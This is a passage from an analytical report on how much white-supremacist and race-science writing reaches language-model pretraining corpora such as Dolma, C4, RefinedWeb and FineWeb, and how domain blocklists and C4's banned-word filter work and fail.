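Sixteen of the thirty texts were extremist or hateful, which is 53%. Gemma and GPT-4o mini had agreed on roughly 200 documents, so about 100 of the 200,000 should qualify, or one in 2,000. Dolma has about 5 billion documents, leaving out computer code:

$$5{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{100}{200{,}000} = 2{,}500{,}000$$

Nikolaev and Mattheis add that even if their count were ten times too high, 250,000 such documents would remain. They do not calculate the sampling error, but it can be estimated. If an expert had read every flagged document and found exactly 100 that qualified, the standard error would be about the square root of 100, or 10, giving a 95% range of about 80 to 120. Scaled up to the whole of Dolma, that range is 2 to 3 million documents.

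Reading only thirty documents adds a larger error. If 16 of 30 qualify, the 95% range for the true share is about 36% to 70%. That is 72 to 140 of the 200 flagged documents, or 1.8 to 3.5 million documents in Dolma. Together, the two errors give a range of roughly 1.7 to 3.7 million. Reading the other 170 or so flagged documents would therefore improve the estimate more than doubling the sample would.

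Chance alone could not make the count ten times too high. That would require fewer than two of the sixteen texts to deserve their labels. The labels are still a weak point, because a single expert applied them and we don't know how often a second would have agreed.

The estimate also depends on which texts are counted. Counting only the ten extremist texts would give about 1.7 million documents in Dolma. Adding hate speech, the borderline talk and the four angry but non-extremist texts would raise the total to 3.5 million. Counting only the four right-wing texts about race, which come closest to white supremacism, would give about 700,000, though with so few cases the true number could easily be 300,000 or 1.5 million.

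Nikolaev and Mattheis call their estimate a lower bound because they had no good way to find documents the models had missed. The 63 documents that Gemma missed support this, although the expert would probably have rejected some of those too.

An estimate of one in 2,000 documents equals 500 per million. By the rough figures from the website counts, Stormfront and VDARE together supplied only about 30 tokens per million in C4. The two figures come from different corpora and use different units, and many of the 500 documents have nothing to do with race. Still, it seems likely that most writing of this kind is on sites other than Stormfront and VDARE.

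### Where the documents came from

Dolma records the web address of each page, so Nikolaev and Mattheis looked up the sources of the texts that the expert had confirmed. Each text came from a different domain. Most of these domains had supplied one or two of the 200,000 documents, but Debka had supplied four and a traditionalist Catholic platform had supplied three.

A few of the domains are openly racist, including a white nationalist blog on WordPress with one document in the sample. Many others don't seem to belong on a list of extremist websites. One is a political blog whose readers argued about the Iraq war, and another is Uncyclopedia, a parody of Wikipedia. A third is Discord Leaks, an investigative archive of chats leaked from extremist groups. It is probably the source of a racist conversation in the expert's sample. If so, the conversation reached Dolma because investigators had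 exposed it.

Nikolaev and Mattheis conclude that domain data has limited value for screening. The most obviously extremist sites supplied one document each, and more of the material came from comments on message boards and general sites. A blocklist of extremist domains would miss those comments, and one long enough to catch them would also remove a lot of ordinary writing.

However, the sample contains only one in every 25,000 documents in Dolma, too few to show how much a blocklist would remove. A site with 2,000 documents in the corpus has only about an 8% chance of appearing in the sample, and a site that appears once could have from several hundred to more than 100,000 documents. Blocking the WordPress blog might therefore remove thousands of pages. To find out, someone would have to count the domains in all of Dolma, as the Washington Post did for C4.

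Kiwi Farms was the exception. Nikolaev and Mattheis already knew the forum was in Dolma, so they searched for it separately and found five documents. That suggests about 125,000 in the whole corpus, with a 95% range of roughly 40,000 to 290,000. The forum's estimated share of Dolma's documents is about sixty times its share of C4's tokens. C4's banned-word filter and heavier crawling of the forum after April 2019 may each explain part of the difference. Despite their doubts about domain data, Nikolaev and Mattheis think the Kiwi Farms result shows that Dolma's builders should have blocked at least some sites.

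### Why an earlier estimate was a hundred times higher

In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) sampled 1% of the files from Common Crawl's late-2020 crawl, filtered them by language, and ran three hate-speech detectors on the remaining 5,835,339 pages. DELIMIT, a neural network trained on social-media posts, flagged 5.24% of the pages. HateSonar, a simpler classifier trained on text from forums and Twitter, flagged 4.02%. The third detector was a list of terms from Hatebase, a database of hateful vocabulary, and 6.38% of the pages contained at least three of these terms.

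Part of the gap between these figures and the Dolma estimate is real, because Dolma's builders had already removed some toxic text. Ordinary quality filtering probably contributes little. Luccioni and Viviano divided their pages into three equal groups according to how well a language model trained on good writing could predict them. DELIMIT flagged 5.77% of the best group and 5.66% of the worst. The same method separated out pornography much better, with pages containing three or more sexual terms making up 0.42% of the best group and 3.11% of the worst.

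Definitions account for much of the rest. The share of pages counted as hate speech falls from 17.78% when one term from the word list is enough to 1.16% when ten are required. Luccioni and Viviano required three because word lists produce many false alarms. The three detectors each flagged close to 5% of pages, but the content they flagged was partly different. The word list picked up slurs, while HateSonar also found debates about racial supremacy and racial conspiracy theories. Many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. Most of that would not meet any of the three definitions of extremism.

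The unit of judgment matters too. A word list needs only three matches anywhere on a page, so a long comment thread has far more chances to match than a short article. Classifiers have the same problem when researchers split a page into pieces and flag the whole page for its worst piece. Take an invented detector that wrongly flags one harmless sentence in a thousand. The chance that it flags a harmless page of fifty sentences is

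$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049$$

That is 4.9%, close to the 2021 rates, without any hate speech. Gemma, in contrast, produced one answer for each whole document.

Detector error is harder to measure, because Luccioni and Viviano do not report how many of the flagged pages were really hateful. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) also found a total near 5%, using a different detector. They ran a safety classifier on about 500 million documents from Dolma 3, a later corpus in the same series. The classifier rates text from 0 to 5 for harm of any kind, and documents scoring at least 3 made up 5.5% of the text. That figure covers much more than hate speech, and it includes any false alarms.

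The classifier comes from *Safety Pretraining* by Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), who wanted to miss as little harmful text as possible. In their own project, they combined its score with a language model's and used whichever was higher, which makes false alarms more common. More false alarms may be acceptable when choosing pages for special treatment, as when Minder and colleagues used the scores mainly to decide which documents should receive added moral commentary. But an approach that favors false alarms is a poor way to estimate how much harmful text a corpus contains.

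### Writing about hate and writing that promotes it

Many false alarms are pages that describe hatred without endorsing it. Maini and colleagues give an example from their data, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The text is a plain historical record that describes the victims and explains that such postcards were popular souvenirs. Their system treated the page as sensitive and rewrote it as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child that lynching was wrong.

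In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) count "topical" pages, which discuss a harmful subject neutrally, as a history of riots does, separately from "toxic" pages, which promote the harm. They had GPT-4o sort a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb (a newer filtered corpus) into five kinds of harm. Two of these are relevant to white supremacism and race science. "Hate and violence" includes promoting racial hatred, and "ideological harm" includes political radicalisation and pseudoscience.

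| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence, toxic | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Hate and violence, topical | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Ideological harm, toxic | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Ideological harm, topical | 0.7% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| All five kinds, toxic | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

Pages that discuss hate or violence outnumber those that promote it by six to one in Common Crawl and by about twelve to one in FineWeb. A detector that responds only to the subject would therefore be wrong about most of the pages it flags. More than half of the 4.1% total for Common Crawl is sexual content. Race science might fall under ideological harm, but Mendu and colleagues don't count it separately, and most of that category probably covers other topics, such as medical misinformation.

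The share of pages promoting hate is slightly higher in the two filtered corpora, C4 and FineWeb, than in raw Common Crawl. One likely reason is that the filters removed many shopping pages, which increases the share of everything else. C4 and FineWeb also contain more news, and GPT-4o made many of its mistakes on news pages.

Mendu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 491 pages that two experts had labelled, including 43 that promoted hate or violence and 59 that only discussed it (topical pages). It found 61% of the 43, and 27% of its flags were wrong, which implies about ten false alarms, or roughly one for every six topical pages. They attribute its weak results on hate largely to reports that repeat someone else's hateful statements. If GPT-4o had misread topical pages in C4 at the same rate, the false alarms alone would have come to almost 0.5% of the corpus, more than the 0.3% it flagged,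 so the test pages must have been harder than typical ones. Mistakes could still make up a large part of the 0.3%, so a difference of a tenth of a percentage point between corpora means very little.

The three studies fit together better when we arrange their results by how much each measure demands of a page:

| Study and corpus | What counts | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Luccioni and Viviano, Common Crawl | one term from a hate list | 17.78% |
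| Luccioni and Viviano, Common Crawl | three terms | 6.38% |
| Luccioni and Viviano, Common Crawl | ten terms | 1.16% |
| Mendu and colleagues, Common Crawl | promotes hate or violence, in GPT-4o's judgment | 0.2% |
| Nikolaev and Mattheis, Dolma | extremist by any definition, in Gemma's judgment | 0.2% |
| Nikolaev and Mattheis, Dolma | the same, with GPT-4o mini agreeing | 0.11% |
| Nikolaev and Mattheis, Dolma | extremist or hateful, projected from the expert's reading | 0.05% |

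GPT-4o and Gemma gave about the same rate with different definitions and corpora. This may be partly a coincidence, since Llama's rate on the same Dolma sample was 0.6%. The second model then cut Gemma's figure by almost half, and the expert's reading cut it by almost half again. The best of these estimates for racist or extremist writing that a careful reader would recognise is about one page in 2,000. The older figure of 4% to 6% is better understood as the share of pages that certain detectors flag.

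### Searching a whole corpus for slurs

Random samples are a poor way to find rare material. A journal with 2,000 papers in Dolma would probably not appear in a random sample of 200,000 documents, and a sample large enough to include it would take a lot of work to classify. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, instead built a searchable index of the German, French, Italian and Swiss German text in a filtered version of FineWeb-2, FineWeb's multilingual counterpart. The index covers about 1.5 terabytes, and most searches take well under a second.

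A search for insults and slurs from a published lexicon matched, on average, about 7,750 pages per German term, 9,160 per French term and 7,360 per Italian term. These numbers do not give the share of hateful pages, partly because one page can match several terms. They are also probably too low, because the search software, Elasticsearch, normally stops counting at 10,000 matches. All three averages are close to that limit, which suggests that many of the terms reached it.

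Researchers also need to read the matches, because a page can contain an offensive term without being hateful. The top results for a rude German phrase meaning "shut your trap" included a translation guide and a shop selling a mug with the phrase on it. In a separate English corpus, a search for an insult aimed at transgender people found an investment firm whose name resembles the insult and a blog post asking people to stop using the word.

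The tool would be more useful with rarer phrases. A researcher could search for the titles of *Mankind Quarterly* papers, or for sentences copied from American Renaissance, and read every match. This could find copies on sites that no domain list includes, as well as pages that quote the papers to criticise them.

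## What domain blocklists contain

Corpus builders can exclude a white-supremacist site without reading its pages by adding its domain to a blocklist. The list they use most comes from the University of Toulouse and is mainly meant to control internet access in schools and universities. It lists few racist sites. The version used for RefinedWeb, the 2023 corpus for the Falcon language models, had 390 entries for hate and racism, compared with 4,516,478 for adult sites.

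### Matching a page's address

Suppose a crawl contains a page at www.vdare.com/articles/example. The filter ignores everything after the host name, www.vdare.com. It looks up that name and then the parent domain, vdare.com, in the blocklist, and drops the page if it finds either. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), a paper on retrieving web pages, describes this method. Each lookup is fast, and takes hardly any longer in a list of five million names than in a list of fifty.

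*FLUX* (2026), a paper on a pretraining corpus, describes a simpler method that looks up only the registered domain, the part of the name that the owner pays for. The two methods give the same result for VDARE but can differ for a blog on a shared platform. If the list contains example.wordpress.com, the first method removes that blog, but the second would normally look up only wordpress.com and miss the entry. If the list contains wordpress.com, both methods remove every blog on the platform.

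A list can also contain the addresses of single pages or sections, which lets a filter remove part of a site. In January 2020 the Toulouse adult list had 1,996,149 domains and 68,212 page or section addresses.

### The Toulouse list

Fabrice Prigent maintains the list and updates it two or three times a week, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (Abadji et al., 2022). People send in sites, and programs find more through search engines, existing indexes and the addresses already on the list. In the notes to the 2020 version, Prigent thanked more than a dozen people for additions to the adult list but nobody for additions to the hate list. The notes also mention scripts that search a network's access log for unsuitable addresses. The file names suggest that these scripts look for pornography.

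The categories reflect what a school might want to keep off its computers. Ecosyste.ms' *UT1 Blacklists*, an index page for a public copy of the list, gives the size of each category in October 2024. The categories total about 5.5 million entries, 85% of them adult sites, though some sites appear in several categories. There are 36,880 shopping sites, 35,279 games sites and 73 sites that explain how to cheat in exams. A few categories contain sites that a school would want to allow, such as those suitable for children under ten.

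The hate category, called "agressif", had 394 entries in October 2024, only four more than in the version used for RefinedWeb. Over the same period, the adult category grew by more than 126,000 entries.

No source confirms that Stormfront, VDARE or American Renaissance is among the 394 sites in the category. Ecosyste.ms gives counts but no names, and the descriptions of RefinedWeb and OSCAR don't name any of the sites. The list is free to download, so anyone could check.

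### RefinedWeb's address filter

Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, describe their address filter as a filter for adult content. But they also included the hate category, so the filter did target some racist sites. These are the categories they chose:

| Category | Entries |
|---|---|
| Adult sites | 4,516,478 |
| Phishing and malware | 42,445 |
| Dating | 3,829 |
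| Gambling (two categories) | 1,434 |
| File hosting | 909 |
| Denial-of-service attacks | 421 |
| Hate and racism | 390 |
| Chat | 244 |
| Sites with some adult content | 153 |

The total is about 4.57 million, so one entry in 11,700 concerned hate or racism.

Penedo and colleagues tried the list on 832 million pages, and it matched 6.04 million of them, or 0.73%. They then checked by hand every entry that had matched more than 4,000 pages, of which there can have been at most about 1,500. Fewer than 100 were mistakes, but these included blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites large enough to account for a significant share of the matches. The team took them off the list, so the final filter removed less than 0.73% of pages. Mistaken entries with fewer matches would have stayed on.

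Penedo and colleagues do not say how many matches came from the hate category. If its entries matched as many pages on average as the rest, they would account for only about 500 of the 6.04 million matches. The real number could be far higher, because one large forum can have more pages than thousands of small pornography sites. But at the rate Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate for Dolma, the 832 million pages would include about 400,000 extremist or hateful ones. To remove them all, the average hate entry would have to match about 800 times as many pages as the average entry in the other categories.

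A second filter looked for suspicious words in the web address, using three word lists. A word from the strictest list led to a ban even inside a longer string, because some sites break up words to avoid filters. Words such as "porn" and "orgy" counted only as whole words. Milder ones such as "sex", "webcam" and "escort" counted only if at least two appeared, which spared many medical and legal pages. To compile the lists, the team used a toxicity classifier to find pages worth checking, which may have turned up some hateful ones. But all the words the team gives as examples are sexual or related to sex work, and no similar word appears in stormfront.org, vdare.com or amren.com (American Renaissance).

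RefinedWeb also blocked sixteen domains, including Wikipedia, Reddit and GitHub, because users were expected to combine it with other corpora that already covered those sites. Blocking each domain took one line. Blocking Stormfront would have been just as easy, so technical difficulty does not explain the small number of hate entries.

### How sites escape

A site may be missing from a blocklist simply because nobody added it. Programs that search a school's access logs find only sites that somebody there has tried to open, and few pupils in Toulouse are likely to read American blogs about race and IQ. Coverage also varies by language. Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models*, thought the list might not cover enough Japanese pages.

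A site can also change its domain. The Daily Stormer used a series of addresses after GoDaddy and Google cancelled its registration in August 2017, and a blocklist needs a separate entry for each one. FineWeb combines crawls from 2013 to 2024, so its blocklist would need every address that a site used in those years. A school only needs to block the addresses that work today, so the person who maintains its list has little reason to keep dead ones. A list that does keep them can wrongly block a harmless business that buys an abandoned domain.

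Racist writing on shared platforms is harder to block. Some of VDARE's former writers now publish on Substack, where each newsletter usually has an address of the form name.substack.com. A filter that checks the full host name can block a single newsletter, but somebody has to find and list each one. Blocking the whole platform would remove a huge amount of unrelated writing. RefinedWeb's builders avoided that by taking blogging platforms off the blocklist, which let through any racist blogs on those platforms that weren't listed individually.

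A blocklist removes only the copies of a text on the sites it names, and Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) note in *The FineWeb Datasets* that aggregators and mirrors spread the same text over many domains. Whether any copy survives can depend on the order of the filters. Suppose a column has n near-identical copies, one of them on a blocked site. If the builder removes duplicates first and keeps one copy at random, the blocklist then removes that last copy with probability 1/n. FineWeb's builders applied the blocklist first, so if the column also appeared on an unblocked site, one copy would survive both steps.

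In RefinedWeb, blocking a site can cause quotations from it to stay in the corpus. One of the dataset's duplicate filters removes every copy of a passage of at least 50 tokens that appears in more than one document. If a blog quotes a long passage from a VDARE column and both pages reach this filter, the filter removes the passage from both. But if the blocklist has already removed VDARE, the blog's quotation is no longer a duplicate and stays.

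### Blocklists in other corpora

Most other corpora that use the Toulouse list use it to identify pornography. Abadji and colleagues used only the adult category, which then had about 3.7 million entries, to label pages in OSCAR, and let users decide whether to remove the labelled pages. *GlotCC* (2024), on a corpus for minority languages, describes labelling pages with all the categories but removing no pages, mainly because of the list's false matches.

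FineWeb uses a blocklist to remove pages, a step taken from RefinedWeb. The FineWeb paper describes the step's purpose as removing adult content but doesn't list the blocklist categories used. It also warns that many toxic or harmful documents remain. Octen-WebGR uses the adult category and four others that cover malicious software and fraud, but not the hate category.

Others may have used more of the list. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes removing every address with a Toulouse label from RedPajama, a corpus whose pages come with filter results attached. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a small German model, gives adult sites, advertising, malware, phishing and fake news as examples of what the model's builders blocked. The fake-news category had 1,085 entries in October 2024, nearly three times as many as the hate category. It could conceivably include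 a race-science site, since critics regard such writing as pseudoscience.

FLUX describes the broadest rule, which removes pages from domains in any category of the Toulouse list. Taken literally, the rule would also exclude banks, newspapers and sites recommended for young children, which have their own categories. But this step removed only 12,057 of about 235 million pages, or one in 20,000, compared with one in 138 in RefinedWeb's test. Either the team used only a small part of the list or its lookup missed most of the matches. So even when we know that builders used the Toulouse list, we know little about what they removed.

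Some corpus builders have made their own lists. *WanJuan-CC* (2024), on an English web corpus, describes a blocklist of about 13 million unsafe domains, nearly three times as many as RefinedWeb's. Its builders added a list of unsafe words and two classifiers, one for toxicity and one for pornography.

To block sites that nobody had listed, Okazaki and colleagues wrote a list of harmful expressions and blocked any host where more than 0.5% of the pages contained one. They also blocked everything on the Toulouse list, hosts where more than 0.1% of pages named a dating site, the large anonymous forum 5ch.net, and Wikipedia, which they planned to add from another source. Together these rules removed 12.4 million of 185.8 million pages, or 6.7%.

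The team set the thresholds to catch as many harmful sites as possible and accepted that it would block many harmless ones. With a list of racial slurs, the same method could find an abusive English forum at a new address. It could also block a newspaper whose readers use slurs in the comments, and it would probably miss a race-science journal, because its writers avoid slurs.

### The case for domain lists

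Checking pages against a domain list takes little computing power. Builders can do it before they extract any text, so the later, slower filters have fewer pages to process. RefinedWeb's builders applied their list before any compute-heavy step.

Public blocklists are also easier to inspect than toxicity classifiers, where it can be hard to tell why a page scored 0.7 and not 0.4. Anyone can look up a site on a public blocklist, and Prigent asks people to report mistakes by email. RefinedWeb's builders found the mistaken entries in their list by sorting it by number of matches and checking the entries with the most.

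A filter that uses only web addresses can't penalise a writer's dialect. One reason Penedo and colleagues gave for using only addresses in RefinedWeb was that classifiers tend to remove too much writing by minorities. A domain list can still harm a minority if somebody wrongly lists its websites, but people can find and correct that error.

For race science, the main advantage of a domain blocklist is that it works regardless of tone. Blocking amren.com removes every page on the site, including the most courteous essays. Classifiers and keyword filters depend on each page's wording, so they can miss American Renaissance's carefully worded pages.

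### The case against

The main weakness of blocklists is coverage. Even a complete list of white-supremacist sites would leave most hateful writing in a corpus, if the scattered sources that Nikolaev and Mattheis found in Dolma are typical. A longer list would also need constant updating, because new blogs appear and old sites move.

Builders also have to decide which sites to list, and people disagree about that much more than about pornography. The Toulouse category has no settled definition. Prigent's notes describe it as "aggressive sites (xenophobe, ..)", Ecosyste.ms has only "Some aggressive sites", and Penedo and colleagues wrote "hate, racism, etc". Stormfront fits all three descriptions. VDARE's campaign against immigration might count as xenophobic, but much of its prose was no more aggressive than that of other political magazines. *Mankind Quarterly* publishes statistical papers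 on race and IQ, which many geneticists would call racist and hereditarians would call science.

A builder could instead start from the groups that the Southern Poverty Law Center or the Anti-Defamation League lists. This would cover VDARE, but it would also expose the builder to disputes over those organisations' labels, such as Charles Murray's objection to his entry. Leaving the sites in is also a choice. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on the original Dolma corpus, describes the criteria behind its own filters and those of other language-model projects as "inherently ideological".

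## C4 with and without its keyword filter

Google's C4 team dropped any page that contained a word from a banned list, but did not block any websites. Dodge and colleagues measured the effect of this rule by making a second copy of C4 without it. They found that the rule had removed about 30 million pages, and that fewer than a third of the removed pages they sampled were largely sexual.

### The cleaning rules

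Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, list the rules they used to turn Common Crawl's extracted text into ordinary English prose:

- Keep a line only if it has at least three words and ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark.
- Delete any line with the word "Javascript", which usually came from a warning to switch it on.
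- Drop any page with fewer than five sentences.
- Drop any page with "lorem ipsum" placeholder text or a curly bracket, a sign of computer code.
- Drop any page with a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words".
- Keep only one copy of any run of three sentences that occurs more than once.
- Drop any page that a language detector rates less than 99% likely to be English.

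### Where the banned words came from

The list began at Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, which used it to filter suggestions from its search box and recommendation engine (*Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, 2012). Staff chose the words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They admitted that the answers were subjective and invited the public to add more words. The project now covers 27 languages.

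The keyword list suits a search box, because a company that sells pictures loses little by never suggesting a listed word such as "sex". Using the same list to filter a corpus removes every page that contains the word, including debates about same-sex marriage.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) reports that the English list has about 400 entries, most of them related to sex. A handful are racial slurs or terms linked to white supremacism, such as "swastika" and "white power". Filtering on those terms removes some neo-Nazi pages, but it also removes pages such as a museum's page about Nazi symbols or a Hindu temple's explanation of the swastika. An essay that argues for white rule passes the filter if it contains none of the listed terms.

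The list can also remove race science by accident. Psychology papers usually report participants' age and sex, so a *Mankind Quarterly* paper on race and IQ could fail the filter because its methods section contains the word "sex", while a blog post summarising the same paper might well pass.

### Thirty million removed pages

The Allen Institute for AI hosts C4 both with and without the word filter. Dodge and colleagues give the size of each version, and subtraction gives the rest:

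| Text | Documents | Tokens | Average tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the word filter | 395 million | 198 billion | 501 |
| With the word filter (C4) | 365 million | 156 billion | 427 |
| Removed by the word filter | 30 million | 42 billion | 1,400 |

The filter removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, because the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the rest. AllenAI's *Dataset Card for C4*, which has exact counts, puts the number of removed pages slightly lower, at 28.5 million. They averaged about 7,050 bytes, compared with 2,270 for the pages that stayed.

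### Why long forum threads are at risk

Every extra word on a page is another chance of a match. If banned words occur at a rate of p per word, any one word is safe with probability 1 − p, and all n words on the page are safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The filter therefore drops the page with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A hypothetical 3,000-word thread from a forum where one word in 5,000 is on the list has about a 45% chance of removal. A hypothetical 1,000-word essay from a magazine where one word in 100,000 is on the list has about a 1% chance. Vocabulary accounts for most of that gap. At 3,000 words, the essay's chance would still be only 3%, while a 1,000-word thread would have an 18% chance.

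About 2% of posts on this forum contain a banned word. If each thread has thirty posts of 100 words on a single web page, the filter removes 45% of the threads, including their harmless posts. A forum that shows ten posts per page would lose about 18% of its text, because a banned word would remove only the ten posts on its page.

Banned words tend to cluster, because one member may swear in every sentence while others never do. The formula treats them as randomly distributed. Clustering puts the same number of banned words on fewer pages, so the filter removes fewer pages than the formula predicts.

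It is tempting to conclude from the average of 1,400 tokens that the filter mostly hit forums, but length alone could produce that figure. If every site used banned words at the same low rate, a page's chance of removal would be roughly proportional to its length, and the removed pages would be longer than average anyway. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, found that the median C4 page has 227 tokens. By their token count, the mean is about 420. If page lengths follow a lognormal curve, a common rough fit for text, then pages picked in proportion to their length would average

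$$420 \times \left(\frac{420}{227}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}440$$

This estimate is very close to the real figure. It is rough, partly because it uses only the pages that passed the filter, but it means we can infer little from the length gap about which kinds of site lost pages.

### Stormfront and VDARE

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how much text from Stormfront or VDARE is in C4 with and without the keyword filter. Dodge and colleagues give no separate figures for either site, and the Washington Post ranked only the filtered corpus. Anyone could do the count, since both versions of C4 are free to download and total about 700 gigabytes. Both went through the punctuation and length rules, so comparing them would isolate the effect of the keyword filter.

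Until someone does it, the formula gives a rough estimate of how much of VDARE's lead over Stormfront the list could explain. By the earlier estimates, VDARE supplied about nine times as many tokens to C4 as Stormfront. If Stormfront's pages resembled the invented threads and VDARE's the invented essays, 55% of Stormfront's text and 99% of VDARE's would have survived. VDARE would have led by about five to one even without the word filter. The list could account for the whole lead only if it removed nearly nine-tenths of Stormfront's threads. In threads of 3,000 words, that would require a rate of about one banned word per 1,400 words.

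The filter could have removed that much of Stormfront. Even where slurs are discouraged, members of a white-supremacist forum have many reasons to write "white power" or "swastika". If a member's signature contained a listed phrase and Common Crawl's text included the signature, the filter would have dropped every page on which that member posted.

### What the removed pages were about

Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups, putting together pages in which similar words were unusually frequent. Sixteen groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

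Some groups consisted of hate speech, so the filter caught part of what people hoped it would, but Dodge and colleagues do not report how large those groups were. The 69% of sampled pages outside the sexual groups were not all harmless, since a group's label describes its typical page and a page in the gaming group can still be abusive. If the sample is representative, the filter removed about 9 million pages from largely sexual groups and 21 million from the others.

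The team then looked at how the filter treated pages that mention particular groups of people. They searched for 22 sets of terms for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and scored each with a measure called pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI} = \log \frac{P(\text{removed} \mid \text{term})}{P(\text{removed})}$$

A term scores zero if the filter removes pages containing that term at the average rate, and above zero if it removes them more often. "Lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", "homosexual" and "heterosexual" had the highest scores. Racial and ethnic terms scored lower. The filter is therefore less likely to remove an essay that compares "blacks" and "whites" than an essay about gay people.

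Many of the removed pages with these terms were pornography. Dodge and colleagues read samples of them and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. If each sample had 50 pages, as the percentages suggest, either figure could be off by more than ten points. Even at the low end of that range, the filter would have removed a lot of harmless writing, some of it about same-sex marriage and dating.

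### Removal rates by dialect

The largest differences were between dialects of English. Dodge and colleagues labeled each page as African American English, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or other, choosing the label to which a model gave the highest probability. Other researchers had trained the model on 60 million tweets and US census data for the places the tweets came from.

| Most likely dialect | Share of pages removed |
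|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

The filter was nearly seven times as likely to remove a page in African American English as one in White-aligned English. The dialect labels may exaggerate this gap, because they came from a model that was trained on tweets and relies on vocabulary. Black speakers commonly use a reclaimed form of one slur on the banned list, so the model may have labelled some pages as African American English because of the same word that led the filter to remove them.

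C4 has little African American English mostly because of the web itself, what Common Crawl collected, or C4's other rules, such as its strict language filter, rather than because of the word filter. Only 0.07% of C4's pages, or about 260,000, are labeled as African American English. At a removal rate of 42%, there would have been about 440,000 before the word filter, which is still only 0.11% of the version without it.

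### What the filter left in

Elazar and colleagues searched ten corpora for terms from a published lexicon of possibly offensive language. The lexicon separates terms for minority groups, such as ethnic slurs, from other offensive words, such as swear words. The table gives matches per million tokens for five of the corpora.

| Corpus | Offensive terms for minorities | Other offensive terms |
|---|---|---|
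| C4 | 1.0 | 0.0003 |
| mC4, English part | 11.6 | 2.4 |
| RedPajama | 14.9 | 276 |
| OSCAR | 18.7 | 495 |
| OpenWebText | 19.2 | 458 |

Elazar and colleagues found only 47 matches for swear words in all of C4, a rate more than a million times lower than OSCAR's. The rate for minority terms was only about 18 times lower, with some 158,000 matches remaining on tens of thousands of pages. This is most likely because Shutterstock's list has hundreds of sexual words but only a handful of slurs, so it misses many terms in the lexicon. Not every match is an insult, since some of the terms have innocent or reclaimed uses.

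mC4, a later multilingual corpus modelled on C4, shows the same pattern. Elazar and colleagues describe C4 as the only one of the ten that used keywords to remove toxic text, but Albalak and colleagues report that mC4's builders used the same list. The numbers fit that account. The English part of mC4 has about 200 times less swearing than OSCAR, but its rate of offensive minority terms is only about a third lower.

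A page can be hostile without containing any listed term. Elazar and colleagues also ran a toxicity classifier on every sentence and counted a page as toxic if at least one sentence was. The lexicon flagged 0.01% of C4's pages, and the classifier flagged 5.75%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the classifier picked up subtler material, but counting a page as toxic because of one sentence also produces many false positives. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports a figure of 0.6% for C4, against 4.3% for GPT-2's training data. None of these figures separates racism from other kinds of toxicity.

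### Why C4's builders used a word list

Raffel and colleagues wanted text that would help a model with tasks such as translation, summarising and answering questions. They grouped offensive language with placeholder text and source code as unlikely to help, and did not present the word list as a way to make a model less racist. They could also discard a lot of text, because their standard training run used 34 billion tokens, less than a quarter of what C4 still had after filtering. A word list also takes little compute to run, and anyone can read it to see why the filter removed a page.

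"Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer" reports that a model trained on C4 beat one trained on an unfiltered version on all seven measures, scoring 71.4 against 68.0 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-comprehension tests. But the unfiltered version was cleaned only with the language filter. The gain could have come entirely from removing menus and duplicates, so the experiment doesn't show what effect the word list had.

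Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of a word list on its own in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, though their list was not the one used for C4. Their small model correctly predicted the last word of a passage 46.2% of the time when trained on the filtered data, against 49.0% when trained on unfiltered data.

Dodge and colleagues advise builders never to use banned-word filters on web text, partly because people can express hatred without any listed word, and because a word's meaning depends on who uses it and where, as with reclaimed slurs. They also expect models trained on the filtered text to work badly on writing by and about minorities, which would make tools such as translation and search less useful to those groups. They did not train models to test this. One visible side effect of the filter is in Google's T5 model, whose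 vocabulary was built from C4. The word "sex" no longer occurred in C4, so T5 has to process it as "s" followed by "ex".

Bender and colleagues object to the list for similar reasons, though they allow, probably fairly, that it may work against pornography and some kinds of hate speech. The list is crude but workable for a corpus builder who mainly wants to remove pornography and has text to spare. It is poorly suited to white-supremacist writing, because only a few of its entries relate to the subject and those entries also remove pages that oppose white supremacy.

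### What builders use now

EleutherAI had trouble using a similar list even just to measure offensive language in the Pile. *The Pile* (2021) mentions deliberate misspellings, words whose meaning depends on context, and slang that changes faster than anyone can update a list.

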